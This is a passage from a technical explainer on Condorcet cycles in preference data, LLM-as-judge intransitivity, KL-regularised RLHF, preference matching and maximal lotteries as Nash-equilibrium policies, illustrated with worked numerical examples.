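Two people labelling the same pair disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is twice the probability that noise alone produces a cycle among three responses. InstructGPT's training labellers disagreed 27.4% of the time. If a different person had labelled each pair, about 14% of all sets of three responses could have formed cycles even if everyone had the same ranking in mind. That is more than the 6% of random populations that are truly cyclic, so a count of cycles in data with one label per pair is almost no evidence of truly cyclic preferences.

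Researchers can separate real cycles from noise by collecting many labels for each pair, but this is expensive. The narrowest majority in the traffic example is 55%. A pair needs about 400 labels for a majority of that size to be two standard errors above an even split. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so a careful test of one prompt would need about 18,000 labels.

The size of a cycle matters as well as its existence. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) discusses two ways to measure inconsistency in pairwise comparisons. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is based on the number of cycles of three. The Hodge decomposition splits the margins into a part that a single ranking can explain and a part that runs around loops. In the traffic example, the margins around the cycle are 40, 50 and 10 points. A ranking explains about 7, 17 and −23 points of these, which leaves a loop of 33 points on every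 comparison. The loop accounts for 79% of the sum of the squared margins, so this cycle is severe. Ignoring a cycle among near-ties would do people very little harm.

### Language models as judges

Many recent measurements concern language models that compare responses in place of people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for labels that GPT-4o gave to responses in a dataset called Nectar. Each label was an average of the points on a five-point scale, weighted by the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each point. By the formula above, a judge with a perfectly coherent ranking and a 2% error rate would produce about as many cycles. The paper also reports that GPT-4o was less intransitive than Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, which also fits the idea that many of these cycles are mistakes. Both models date from 2024,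 so current judges may have different rates.

By contrast, *ELSPR* (2025) describes the intransitivity of even advanced judges such as GPT-4 as significant, and notes that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates had little success. Papers may disagree partly because they define intransitivity differently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) records a violation whenever a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, so a tie between A and C would count as a violation if the judge could declare ties.

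*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) criticises simple counts for a different reason. Suppose a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C. A simple count records the same violation whether the judge has a 0% or a 49% chance of preferring A to C, although 49% is almost consistent with a ranking. The paper therefore also measures the size of each violation.

Some of a judge's cycles may occur because it switches between several coherent rankings, rather than because it makes errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this explanation after examining repeated forced choices between the same items. Combining choices made under different rankings can create a cycle, just as combining different people's choices can. Testing whether a few rankings predict the model's choices is better than counting cycles, because extra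 rankings would not improve the predictions if the cycles came from random errors around one ranking.

We could learn little about the public from even a perfect measurement of judges' cycles, because a judge's cycles show that one system is inconsistent, while a Condorcet cycle can arise among people who are each consistent. Judges matter more directly when developers use them to supply the training labels, because the reward model is then trained to fit the judges' cycles too.

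### Cycles without voters

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one Condorcet cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It used results from HELM, a public benchmark collection, and treated measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters choosing between models. To guard against trivial cycles, the researchers made a measure abstain when two models were nearly level. This is one of two frequently cited kinds of evidence that don't involve public opinion.

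However, they searched every set of three of the six measures for any three models that formed a cycle. Even with only ten models, that would be 2,400 combinations of measures and models per subject. Three voters with random rankings form a cycle over three models 1 time in 18, so such a search should easily find at least one. The result shows that models are hard to rank when they differ in accuracy, speed and brevity, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences form cycles.

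The second kind of evidence is cyclic data that researchers have built on purpose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four such datasets, each with between 216 and 363 examples, from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It created cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for instance by preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. These datasets are a fair test of whether a model can learn cycles, but their size doesn't show how often people hold such preferences.

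### People's votes on language models

On the website LMArena, people enter their own prompts, compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used its public data to compute a maximal lottery over models in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. The lottery assigned all the probability to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is evidence against a cycle among the top models, because a maximal lottery can put all its probability on one model only if no other model beats it. However, the researchers treat pairs that nobody compared as ties. Lower-ranked models could still form cycles. The votes also cover many prompts, so a model can win overall even if people's preferences over responses to particular prompts are cyclic.

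Combining groups can hide a cycle too. Khalaf and colleagues give a made-up example in which English-language users have a clear favourite among three models and Spanish-language users have a cycle. In it, the pooled preferences contain a cycle only if more than half of the users are Spanish-language users. Combining groups can also create a cycle, as in the traffic example, where none of the three groups has one of its own.

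From the real votes, the researchers calculated the chance that two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would have majorities favouring opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the chance was between 42% and 47%, mostly because English prompts gave different results from prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. These five pairs are a poor guide to the typical level of disagreement, but they show that real groups differ systematically, which a real cycle requires.

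To deal with such differences, Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst-case win rate over a range of possible populations. A setting ρ controls how much of the population can shift from one group to another. At ρ = 0 the result is an ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 the possible populations include ones made up entirely of any one group. When they divided the LMArena votes among four language groups, the robust lottery gave probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, increasing ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The pattern was similar in HUMAINE, another set of votes, when they grouped people by ethnicity.

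Randomising can be worthwhile even without a cycle. Suppose there are only two responses, and 80% of one group prefers the first while 80% of another group prefers the second. A policy that always gives the first response has a win rate of 20% in the second group against a rival that always gives the second. Choosing between the responses with a coin flip raises the worst-case win rate to 35%. A maximal lottery guarantees one half for a single population, but no policy can guarantee that in both of these groups.

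Khalaf and colleagues also refer to "significant evidence" that preferences in this field are often intransitive. One of the three works they cite for this is *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, whose cyclic datasets were deliberately constructed. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, also describe the preferences of mixed populations as often intransitive. Their general argument, which comes from Condorcet, is that individuals with coherent preferences can form a group whose preferences are incoherent. This establishes that cycles are possible, but not how common they are.

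Ma and colleagues also explain why the frequency is hard to measure. Each voter sees only a few of the available models for any prompt, so most comparisons are missing. Their method estimates the missing preferences from votes on other prompts. This may work well for choosing models, but a cycle among estimated preferences could come from the estimation rather than from what voters prefer.

None of this evidence gives a rate of cyclic preferences for the case that matters most to RLHF, in which many people compare several substantially different responses to the same disputed question. The evidence doesn't support claims that such preferences are usually cyclic or that they rarely are.

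### What elections can add

Elections are useful evidence here because, unlike labelling, they have few candidates and many voters. In a large electorate, sampling error is negligible unless the candidates are nearly tied. If all voters followed a single Luce model with unequal weights, a large election would almost never produce a cycle.

Liu and colleagues cite a real case that Kurrild-Klitgaard described in 2001 as an example of Condorcet's paradox in a large electorate. It is better evidence for cycles in public opinion than the theorems about small panels, because it is hard to attribute to having too few voters. But it is a single example, chosen because it contained a cycle, so it cannot be used to estimate how common cycles are. Rates from elections also might not apply to language models, because parties and candidates often line up from left to right, which makes cycles less likely,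 and answers to an open question may not line up in this way.

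## When does a policy trained on a reward give varied answers?

A policy trained on a reward gives varied answers if responses tie for the highest reward, or if the KL penalty stops it from settling on one. In both cases, the proportions of the answers usually have little to do with which mixture would be safe against rivals.

### The reward alone favours one answer

For a single prompt, the average reward of a policy π is

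E[r] = Σ π(y) · r(y)

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for its responses, so it can't exceed the highest reward available. A pure policy that always gives a response with the highest reward is therefore optimal, and a mixed policy is optimal only if all the responses it gives have that same reward.

The formula is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from y2 to y1 changes the average by the same amount whether the policy gives y1 1% of the time or 98% of the time. If moving one point raises the average, moving all of y2's probability to y1 raises it the most.

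In the traffic example, the fitted rewards are 0.20 for the charge (y1), 0.07 for cheaper buses (y2) and −0.27 for no change (y3). Always giving y1 earns an average reward of 0.20, while an even split earns zero. The maximal lottery, which the next section shows is 50% y1, 10% y2 and 40% y3, also earns about zero. A developer who looked only at the average reward would see no reason to prefer the maximal lottery to the even split, and would reject both in favour of always giving y1.

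Full optimisation makes a policy always give the response with the highest reward, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses where 51% of people prefer the first. Their Bradley–Terry rewards differ by only log(51/49), or about 0.04, but the fully optimised policy gives the first response every time.

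That outcome ignores 49% of people, but no other response beats it. With only two responses, the one that 51% prefer is the Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery would also give it every time. Collapsing to one response is a problem when there is no Condorcet winner, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* points out that fully optimised RLHF still tends to do so in that case.

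If several responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal, so the mixture that training produces depends on the starting policy and on chance. Exact ties are rare because developers fit rewards to noisy data.

### What the KL penalty adds

The penalised objective is E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Its exact solution, mentioned earlier, is the policy

p(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ)

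Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(p(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference policy cancels and we are left with

τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ p)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals p, so p is the unique optimum.

The next table applies the formula to the traffic example, with a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time. The last column shows the policy's win rate against its strongest rival.

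| τ | y1 | y2 | y3 | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 46% |
| 0.062 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 48% |
| Close to zero | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

The policy is mixed for every positive τ, but more mixing does not always make it harder to beat. At τ = 1, it is slightly easier to beat than a policy that always gives y1. The best value of τ is about 0.062, because the policy then gives y2 just often enough to protect against y3. No value of τ raises the policy's worst-case win rate above 48%.

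A two-point shortfall is small enough that a developer might reasonably accept it. But a developer can't find the best τ from the reward model, because the best τ depends on the true margins around the cycle, which the fitted rewards don't contain.

A real reference policy isn't uniform either. Suppose it gives y1 and y2 10% of the time each and y3 80% of the time. At τ = 1 the trained policy still gives y3 about 73% of the time, even though y3 has the lowest reward. At τ = 0.1 it gives y1 75% of the time. The rewards determine how much each probability changes. Halpern and colleagues note that a response with a higher Borda score than another always has a higher ratio of new probability to old. It can still be much less likely than the other response if the reference policy rarely gave it.

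If two responses have the same reward, their exponential factors are equal, so the optimum keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy. In a symmetric cycle, this applies to every response. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer y1 to y2, two-thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two-thirds prefer y3 to y1. All three Borda scores are equal, so the fitted rewards tie and the optimum is the reference policy, as it was for the traffic example with majority-vote labels. By symmetry, however, the maximal lottery is an even split. If the reference policy is 80% y1, 15% y2 and 5% y3, the trained policy will be the same, and it will win only 39% of the time against a rival that always gives y3.

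Training may not preserve even these proportions. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, distinguish between variety lost because the optimum requires it and variety lost because of the optimisation process. Training on the model's own samples tends to concentrate probability on responses that are already common, even if the objective treats rarer ones as equally good.

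One example has 100 possible actions, divided into four quarters, two of which earn a reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, kept using both rewarded quarters with any positive KL penalty. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, collapsed to one of them however large the penalty was. Its optimum favours responses that resemble the examples shown to the copy, which are usually the common ones. The KL penalty therefore preserves variety only if the rest of the objective doesn't counteract it.

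### Could a different reward produce the right mixture?

The formula that DPO uses to read a reward off a policy also supplies a suitable reward for any mixture that gives every response a positive probability. For a target p, the reward is

r(y) = τ · log(p(y) / π_ref(y))

With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, rewards of 0.41 for y1, −1.20 for y2 and 0.18 for y3 produce the 50/10/40 mixture. So the second stage of RLHF can produce a maximal lottery. If the lottery gives some responses zero probability, the second stage can still approximate it as closely as we like. But the first stage, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons, does not produce the reward this requires.

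Under the Bradley–Terry model, the required rewards imply that 80% of people prefer y3 to y2, but 75% actually prefer y2 to y3. The maximal lottery gives y3 four times as often as y2 because y3 is the only response that beats y1. However, y3 has the lowest average win rate of the three, so an accurately fitted reward model ranks it last.

Adjusting τ cannot fix this. With a uniform reference policy, the formula keeps the responses in the order of their rewards, so no τ makes y3 more likely than y2. At τ = 1, a reference policy of about 40% y1, 9% y2 and 51% y3 would turn the fitted rewards into the right mixture. But the reference policy is trained to imitate written responses, and nothing in that training would lead it to these proportions.

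Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove a general version of this result for maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π(y), and it is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly. They show that for any set of possible rewards, there is another reward whose entropy-regularised optimum is the policy with the best worst case over the set. That reward is the logarithm of this policy. They admit that finding this "magical reward function" requires solving the original problem first.

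They also describe a problem in which the right reward is easy to write down. Suppose each person wants one particular response and keeps asking the model until it appears. If a share p(y) of people want response y, the average number of attempts is Σ p(y)/π(y). This average is lowest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y), and a reward of ½ log p(y) with an entropy bonus of weight one produces that policy.

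In the traffic example, y1 is the first choice of 45% of people, y2 of 30% and y3 of 25%. The best policy for this purpose gives y1, y2 and y3 about 39%, 32% and 29% of the time, and people need 2.95 attempts on average. A policy that always gave y1 would never satisfy the other 55%. Variety is valuable here for a different reason from resisting rivals, and the best proportions are different too. The developer would also need to know people's first choices, which generally can't be inferred from win rates between pairs.

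### A small change in the public

A fully optimised reward can also be unstable. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three groups of people, each of which cares about one comparison and is indifferent to the other two.

- The first group prefers y2 to y1.
- The second group prefers y1 to y3.
- The third group prefers y3 to y2.

If the groups are the same size, the preferences form a symmetric cycle, the rewards tie, and the maximal lottery is an even split. If the first group is instead 32% of the population and the other two are 34% each, y1 has the highest Borda score because only the first group objects to it, and a fully optimised policy always gives y1. If the first group is 34% and the others are 33% each, the policy always gives y2. The maximal lottery hardly changes. Its probabilities for y1, y2 and y3 are 34%, 34% and 32% when the first group is 32% of the population,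 and 33%, 33% and 34% when it is 34%.

An error of two percentage points in one group's size is well within the range expected from most samples of labellers, so this instability matters. The instability is a fair criticism of full optimisation, but less so of RLHF with a KL penalty. In the first population, the fitted rewards are only about 0.013 for y1, zero for y3 and −0.013 for y2. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives y1 38% of the time. At τ = 0.01, it gives y1 75% of the time. For any positive τ, the policy changes smoothly with the group sizes, but more steeply as τ falls. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that strong optimisation can magnify small errors in the reward.

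### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for training that leads a model to disregard minority preferences almost entirely. Full optimisation can cause it, and they argue that the reference policy can too, even at ordinary values of τ and with a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly.

With two responses, the formula for the optimum becomes a rule about odds:

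odds after training = odds under the reference policy × e^(reward gap/τ)

With τ = 1 and perfect Bradley–Terry rewards, the second factor equals the odds among people. A reference policy that strongly favours the less popular response can therefore make the trained model favour it too, as in the earlier comparison of RLHF with DPO. If the reference policy almost never gives a response, the trained model will almost never give it either. Stopping training early can reduce this bias towards the reference policy but not remove it, because the optimum itself is biased. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family doesn't remove it either.

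Xiao and colleagues tested whether such lopsided reference policies occur by sampling pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length may explain the imbalance. For example, ten extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, make a response 1,024 times less likely.

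This is weak evidence that the models disregard minority opinions, because it concerns individual texts. A model can recommend the traffic charge in thousands of ways, each very unlikely. If all these texts have the same reward, their total probability follows the same formula as before, with the total reference probability of recommending the charge in place of the reference probability of one text. Two texts can differ in probability by a factor of a thousand even when the recommendations they express are equally common.

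### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose a different target for the trained policy:

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(z))

With two responses and an accurate reward model, this policy gives each response as often as people prefer it, so a 51–49 split in opinion produces a 51–49 split in answers. They call this preference matching and recommend it only for prompts whose answers depend on opinion.

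They then look for a term R(π(y)) which, added to the reward, makes this policy the optimum. If a policy maximises Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))], every response must satisfy

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R′(π(y)) = constant

At the target policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this leaves an equation for R alone, whose solution is

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants can depend on the prompt but do not affect the optimal policy. The average of −log π is the entropy, so preference matching means adding the entropy to the reward with a weight of one. The ordinary KL penalty fails to match preferences because it also contains the reference policy. The two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy is uniform and τ is one.

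In the traffic example, the preference-matching policy is therefore the one in the table for τ = 1, which gives the responses 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. Its worst-case win rate is 44%. A preference-matching policy can lose even when preferences don't form a cycle. If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, a policy that gives that response 70% of the time wins only 44% of the time against one that always gives it. Preference matching may be a good way to reflect a range of opinion, but it is not a way to find a policy that no rival can beat.

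Whether preference matching reflects people's opinions also depends on the Bradley–Terry model being accurate. In the earlier colour example, three of the five people ranked blue first, two ranked red first, and nobody ranked green first. With the fitted rewards, the preference-matching policy gives red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a perfect reward model, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits such a population perfectly.

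The number of ways to word a response also affects its share. If y3 has two wordings, each with the same reward as before, the formula includes both, and y3's share rises from 25% to 40% although nobody's opinion has changed. The KL penalty prevents this increase if the two wordings split the original reference probability between them.

This problem is severe for language models, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues applied their method directly to OPT-1.3B, the perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model chooses between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. They therefore devised a conditional version that applies the entropy bonus to responses the reference policy gives with at least a chosen probability, and the KL penalty to the rest. In theory,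 this version matches preferences among the responses above the threshold.

The researchers measured success by comparing the model's relative probabilities for two sampled responses with the preferences that the reward model implied. The mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, though neither model came close to matching the target. The better match is not evidence of more varied answers, because the entropy of Llama-2-7B's outputs fell from 1.05 to 0.79 in the same comparison, while the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The theorem may not apply directly to these experiments, because the researchers probably applied the threshold to individual tokens. They used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, and a whole response of a hundred tokens almost never has a probability that high.

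### Robust to a wrong reward

Another argument for the KL penalty is that it makes a policy robust to mistakes in the reward, which is different from being robust to disagreement.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the idea with a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal. A robot trained only on reward learned one route. When the researchers added an obstacle, this robot nearly always hit it. A robot trained with an entropy bonus learned many routes and often got round the obstacle.

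The mathematical version imagines an adversary who sees the policy and then replaces the reward r with another reward r′. For the KL penalty, the identity is

E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the lowest E[r′] the adversary can achieve, subject to Σ π_ref(y) · e^((r(y) − r′(y))/τ) ≤ 1

The condition limits the adversary, who can cut one response's reward only by raising another's, and large cuts require very large increases. The rewards that satisfy this condition form the robust set. For every reward in this set, the policy earns at least the value of the original penalised objective. So a developer who maximises that objective also maximises the policy's worst-case reward over a range of possible errors in the reward.

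In the traffic example, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the adversary's best reply to the optimal policy is to set all three rewards to about 0.02. Every policy then earns the same reward, so the developer gains nothing by switching. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) identifies this indifference as characteristic of an equilibrium between the policy and the adversary.

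*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves a related result for a general class of convex penalties, and *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that familiar penalties can be derived from suitable sets of uncertain rewards.

Eysenbach and Levine's work seemed to imply that an entropy-regularised policy is not robust to the reward it was trained on, and that a larger entropy bonus shrinks the robust set. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusions by replacing the entropy with the KL divergence from a uniform policy. With three responses and τ = 1, the two objectives differ only by the constant log 3, so they have the same optimal policy, but the constant changes which rewards count as robust. With the KL divergence, the robust set includes the original reward and grows with τ, as one would expect. A larger set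 is not always better, though, because the guaranteed reward falls as τ rises.

### Robust to rivals

Robustness to rivals can be put in the same form. Against a rival that always gives y1, a response's "reward" is the share of people who prefer it to y1, with a response counting as half against itself. The three rivals in the traffic example therefore define three rewards:

| Rival always gives | Reward for y1 | Reward for y2 | Reward for y3 |
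|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| y2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A maximal lottery is the policy with the best worst case over these three rewards. Training with the KL penalty gives the policy with the best worst case over a different set of rewards, defined by the fitted reward, the reference policy and τ. A policy that does well over one set need not do well over the other.

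The KL result also implies a lower bound on the policy's win rate against any rival. Adding a constant to every fitted reward leaves the policy unchanged, so we can raise all three rewards together as long as the rewards in the table stay within the robust set. At τ = 1, this guarantees a win rate of at least 43.7%, close to the policy's true worst case of 44.2%. Both figures are lower than the 50% guaranteed by a maximal lottery and the 45% guaranteed by always giving y1.

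To do better, the developer has to choose the reward with the rivals in mind. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) tested a way of doing this on problems with five actions and five randomly drawn rewards. They searched for a reward whose robust set contained all five rewards and whose guarantee was as high as possible. Over ten problems, the resulting policies achieved on average 91% of the best possible worst case, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for optimising each action's lowest reward. The same search could use the rewards in the table above, but it would need the win rates between every pair of responses, which the fitted scores don't contain.

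## Which randomised response cannot be beaten by any other?

A maximal lottery is a randomised response with a win rate of at least one half against every other response. One exists for any preferences, even cyclic ones, over a finite set of responses. In the traffic example, it recommends the charge 50% of the time, cheaper buses 10% of the time and no change 40% of the time.

### A game between two policies

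Imagine that two players each choose a policy for the same prompt, without seeing the other's choice. We draw one response from each policy, and the second player pays the first the margin between them, M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). If the policies are p and q, the first player's expected payoff is

Σ p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z)

Each player gains what the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and M(z, y) = −M(y, z). The win rate is one half plus half the expected margin, so a policy whose expected margin is never negative always has a win rate of at least one half.

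Let v be the highest expected margin that the first player can guarantee. By symmetry, v is also the highest that the second player can guarantee. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that these two guarantees add up to zero in a zero-sum game if both players can randomise. So v = 0, and some policy guarantees an expected margin of at least zero.

This argument fails if the players can't randomise. In the traffic example, the best pure policy always gives y1, which guarantees only −10 points. The two guarantees would then add up to −20 points instead of zero.

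To find a maximal lottery, we only have to consider rivals that always give one response. The expected margin against a mixed rival is an average of the margins against the responses it gives, so it can't be negative if none of them is. This turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently:

maximise v, subject to Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ v for every response z, with p(y) ≥ 0 and Σ p(y) = 1

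Solving the program requires the margin for every pair of responses, which means 499,500 margins for 1,000 responses. The set of all texts up to some maximum length is finite, so it has a maximal lottery, but the set is too large to list. Developers therefore train a model towards the equilibrium instead of solving the program directly.

### Solving the traffic example

A policy's expected margin against itself is always zero. This is also the average of its margins against the responses it gives, weighted by how often it gives them. In a maximal lottery none of those margins is negative, so each must be exactly zero. In a three-way cycle the lottery has to use all three responses, which gives three equations:

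- against y1: −0.4 · p(y2) + 0.1 · p(y3) = 0
- against y2: 0.4 · p(y1) − 0.5 · p(y3) = 0
- against y3: −0.1 · p(y1) + 0.5 · p(y2) = 0

The first equation requires y3 to be four times as likely as y2, so that y3's 10-point wins offset y2's 40-point losses against a rival that always gives y1. The third equation requires y1 to be five times as likely as y2. The only solution is 50% y1, 10% y2 and 40% y3.

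In any three-way cycle, the same algebra gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here y2 beats y3 by 50 points, y3 beats y1 by 10 and y1 beats y2 by 40, so the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 are 50%, 10% and 40%.

| Rival always gives | Wins from y1 | Wins from y2 | Wins from y3 | Total win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 × 50% | 0.1 × 30% | 0.4 × 55% | 50% |
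| y2 | 0.5 × 70% | 0.1 × 50% | 0.4 × 25% | 50% |
| y3 | 0.5 × 45% | 0.1 × 75% | 0.4 × 50% | 50% |

Always giving y1 has a worst case of 45%, and RLHF with the best possible KL weight reached 48% with a uniform reference policy.

Oddly, this rule can make a response less likely when it becomes more popular. Suppose all three margins in a cycle are 20 points, so the lottery is an even split. Some people then move y1 above y2, which raises that margin to 40 points and leaves the other two unchanged. The proportions become 20, 20 and 40, so y1's probability falls from 33% to 25%. The probability of y3 rises to 50%, because y3 beats y1 and so offsets y1's larger margin over y2. Anyone who wants a response's probability to measure its support will find this hard to accept.

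The guarantee also applies only before the response is drawn. Once the policy has given y2, 70% of people would have preferred y1. Whichever response in the cycle is drawn, a majority would have preferred another, and no policy can avoid this.

### One solution with several names

Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in the 1960s as a way to combine voters' preferences, and Peter Fishburn developed their theory in 1984. Halpern and colleagues note that others later rediscovered them, once as the "game theory method" of voting and once in research on dueling bandits, which are learning problems where an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Researchers in that field call the solution the von Neumann winner, and Ma and colleagues confirm that it is the same as a maximal lottery.

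Munos and colleagues brought the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. They suggest starting from a language model that has instructions to choose between two answers, then training it on human labels. NLHF then looks for the policy

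π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π against π′, averaged over prompts. If a policy can treat every prompt separately, the best policy solves each prompt's game. Without a KL penalty, it therefore gives a maximal lottery for each prompt.

A preference model also avoids the Borda count's dependence on which other responses are in the data. If every pair has enough labels, adding copies of a third response doesn't change the model's prediction for the other two. The model still has to extrapolate the share of people who prefer one response to the other for any pair that nobody compared.

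In 2024, Swamy and colleagues proposed a closely related training method, whose target they called the minimax winner. In 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues connected this work to voting theory in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They proved that the NLHF objective gives a maximal lottery if it counts a person who has no preference between two responses as half a vote for each.

Leaving out those half votes can make the less popular response the more common one. Suppose 40% of people prefer y1 to y2, 30% prefer y2 to y1 and 30% are indifferent. The maximal lottery always gives y1. If the payoff counts only strict preferences, and identical responses score zero, the lottery with the best worst-case payoff gives y1 43% of the time and y2 57% of the time.

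The original version of NLHF avoids this mistake because Munos and colleagues assume that the two shares for any pair add up to one, and they use one half for indifferent people in their example. Ordinary labels also contain the half votes if indifferent labellers choose at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that these labellers may instead favour whichever response appears first on the screen, so the developer should randomise the order.

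### When the lottery gives only one response

If no pair of responses is exactly tied, a maximal lottery is pure if and only if there is a Condorcet winner.

If y is a Condorcet winner, a policy that always gives y is a maximal lottery, because it has a positive margin against every other response and a margin of zero against itself. It is the only one, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to the policy that always gives y.

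Suppose instead that always giving y is a maximal lottery. Then no response has a positive margin against y, and since there are no ties, y beats every other response. So y is a Condorcet winner.

If there are no ties, a mixed maximal lottery must use at least three responses. If it used only two, one of them would beat the other, and always giving the winner would beat the lottery. With ties, there can be several maximal lotteries. For example, if the public splits 50–50 between the only two responses, every mixture of them is maximal. Halpern and colleagues note that such cases are exceptional and that the lottery is usually unique.

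If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, so fully optimising either RLHF or NLHF gives the same pure policy. The two methods differ only when that model is wrong. In the colour example, RLHF chooses red every time and NLHF chooses blue every time. NLHF randomises only when every individual response would lose to some other response, so it is not a general method for producing varied answers.

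A Condorcet winner can also be a poor choice if people care about some comparisons much more than others. *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, a forum post, gives the example of a robot that buys fruit for Ann, who likes only one of apples, bananas and oranges. The robot assigns each the same probability. It can buy ten of one fruit or a basket with one of each. The basket has a two-thirds chance of being better than ten of any one fruit, so the maximal lottery always buys the basket. But the basket gives Ann only one fruit she likes, while ten of any one fruit would give her 3.3 on average.

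The same thing happens if we replace Ann's possible tastes with three equal groups of people. Win rates measure how many people prefer one response to another, but not how strongly, so a policy that no other policy can beat may still leave people less satisfied on average than another would.

### Which responses can appear

When there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery can include only members of the Smith set, which is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. This set is the top tier of the division described earlier.

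To see why, suppose a policy p sometimes gave a response from outside the Smith set. If p never gives a member of the Smith set, any member beats it. Otherwise, consider a rival that gives only the members of the Smith set that p gives, in the same relative proportions. When p draws a member of the set, the two policies tie on average, because both are drawing from the same distribution. When p draws a response from outside the set, it loses on average. The rival therefore beats p, so in either case p isn't a maximal lottery.

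*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves this result for preferences without ties, and calls the Smith set the Condorcet winning set. A method with this property is Smith consistent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that Smith consistency matters more for language models than Condorcet winners do, because one text is unlikely to beat every other possible text. For example, there may be no single best summary of the French Revolution, but a group of good ones that each beat every summary outside the group.

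This guarantee rules out more when the Smith set is smaller. In the traffic example, the set contains all three responses, so Smith consistency rules out nothing and the lottery's useful guarantee is its win rate. If there are many responses and majorities go either way at random, one cycle will very probably include every response, and the Smith set will then contain them all.

The lottery can be more selective than the Smith set. If the set has three members, the lottery uses all of them, but with four or more it may leave some out. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which every majority is two-thirds:

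| | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | y2 | y3, y4 |
| y2 | y3, y4 | y1 |
| y3 | y1, y4 | y2 |
| y4 | y1 | y2, y3 |

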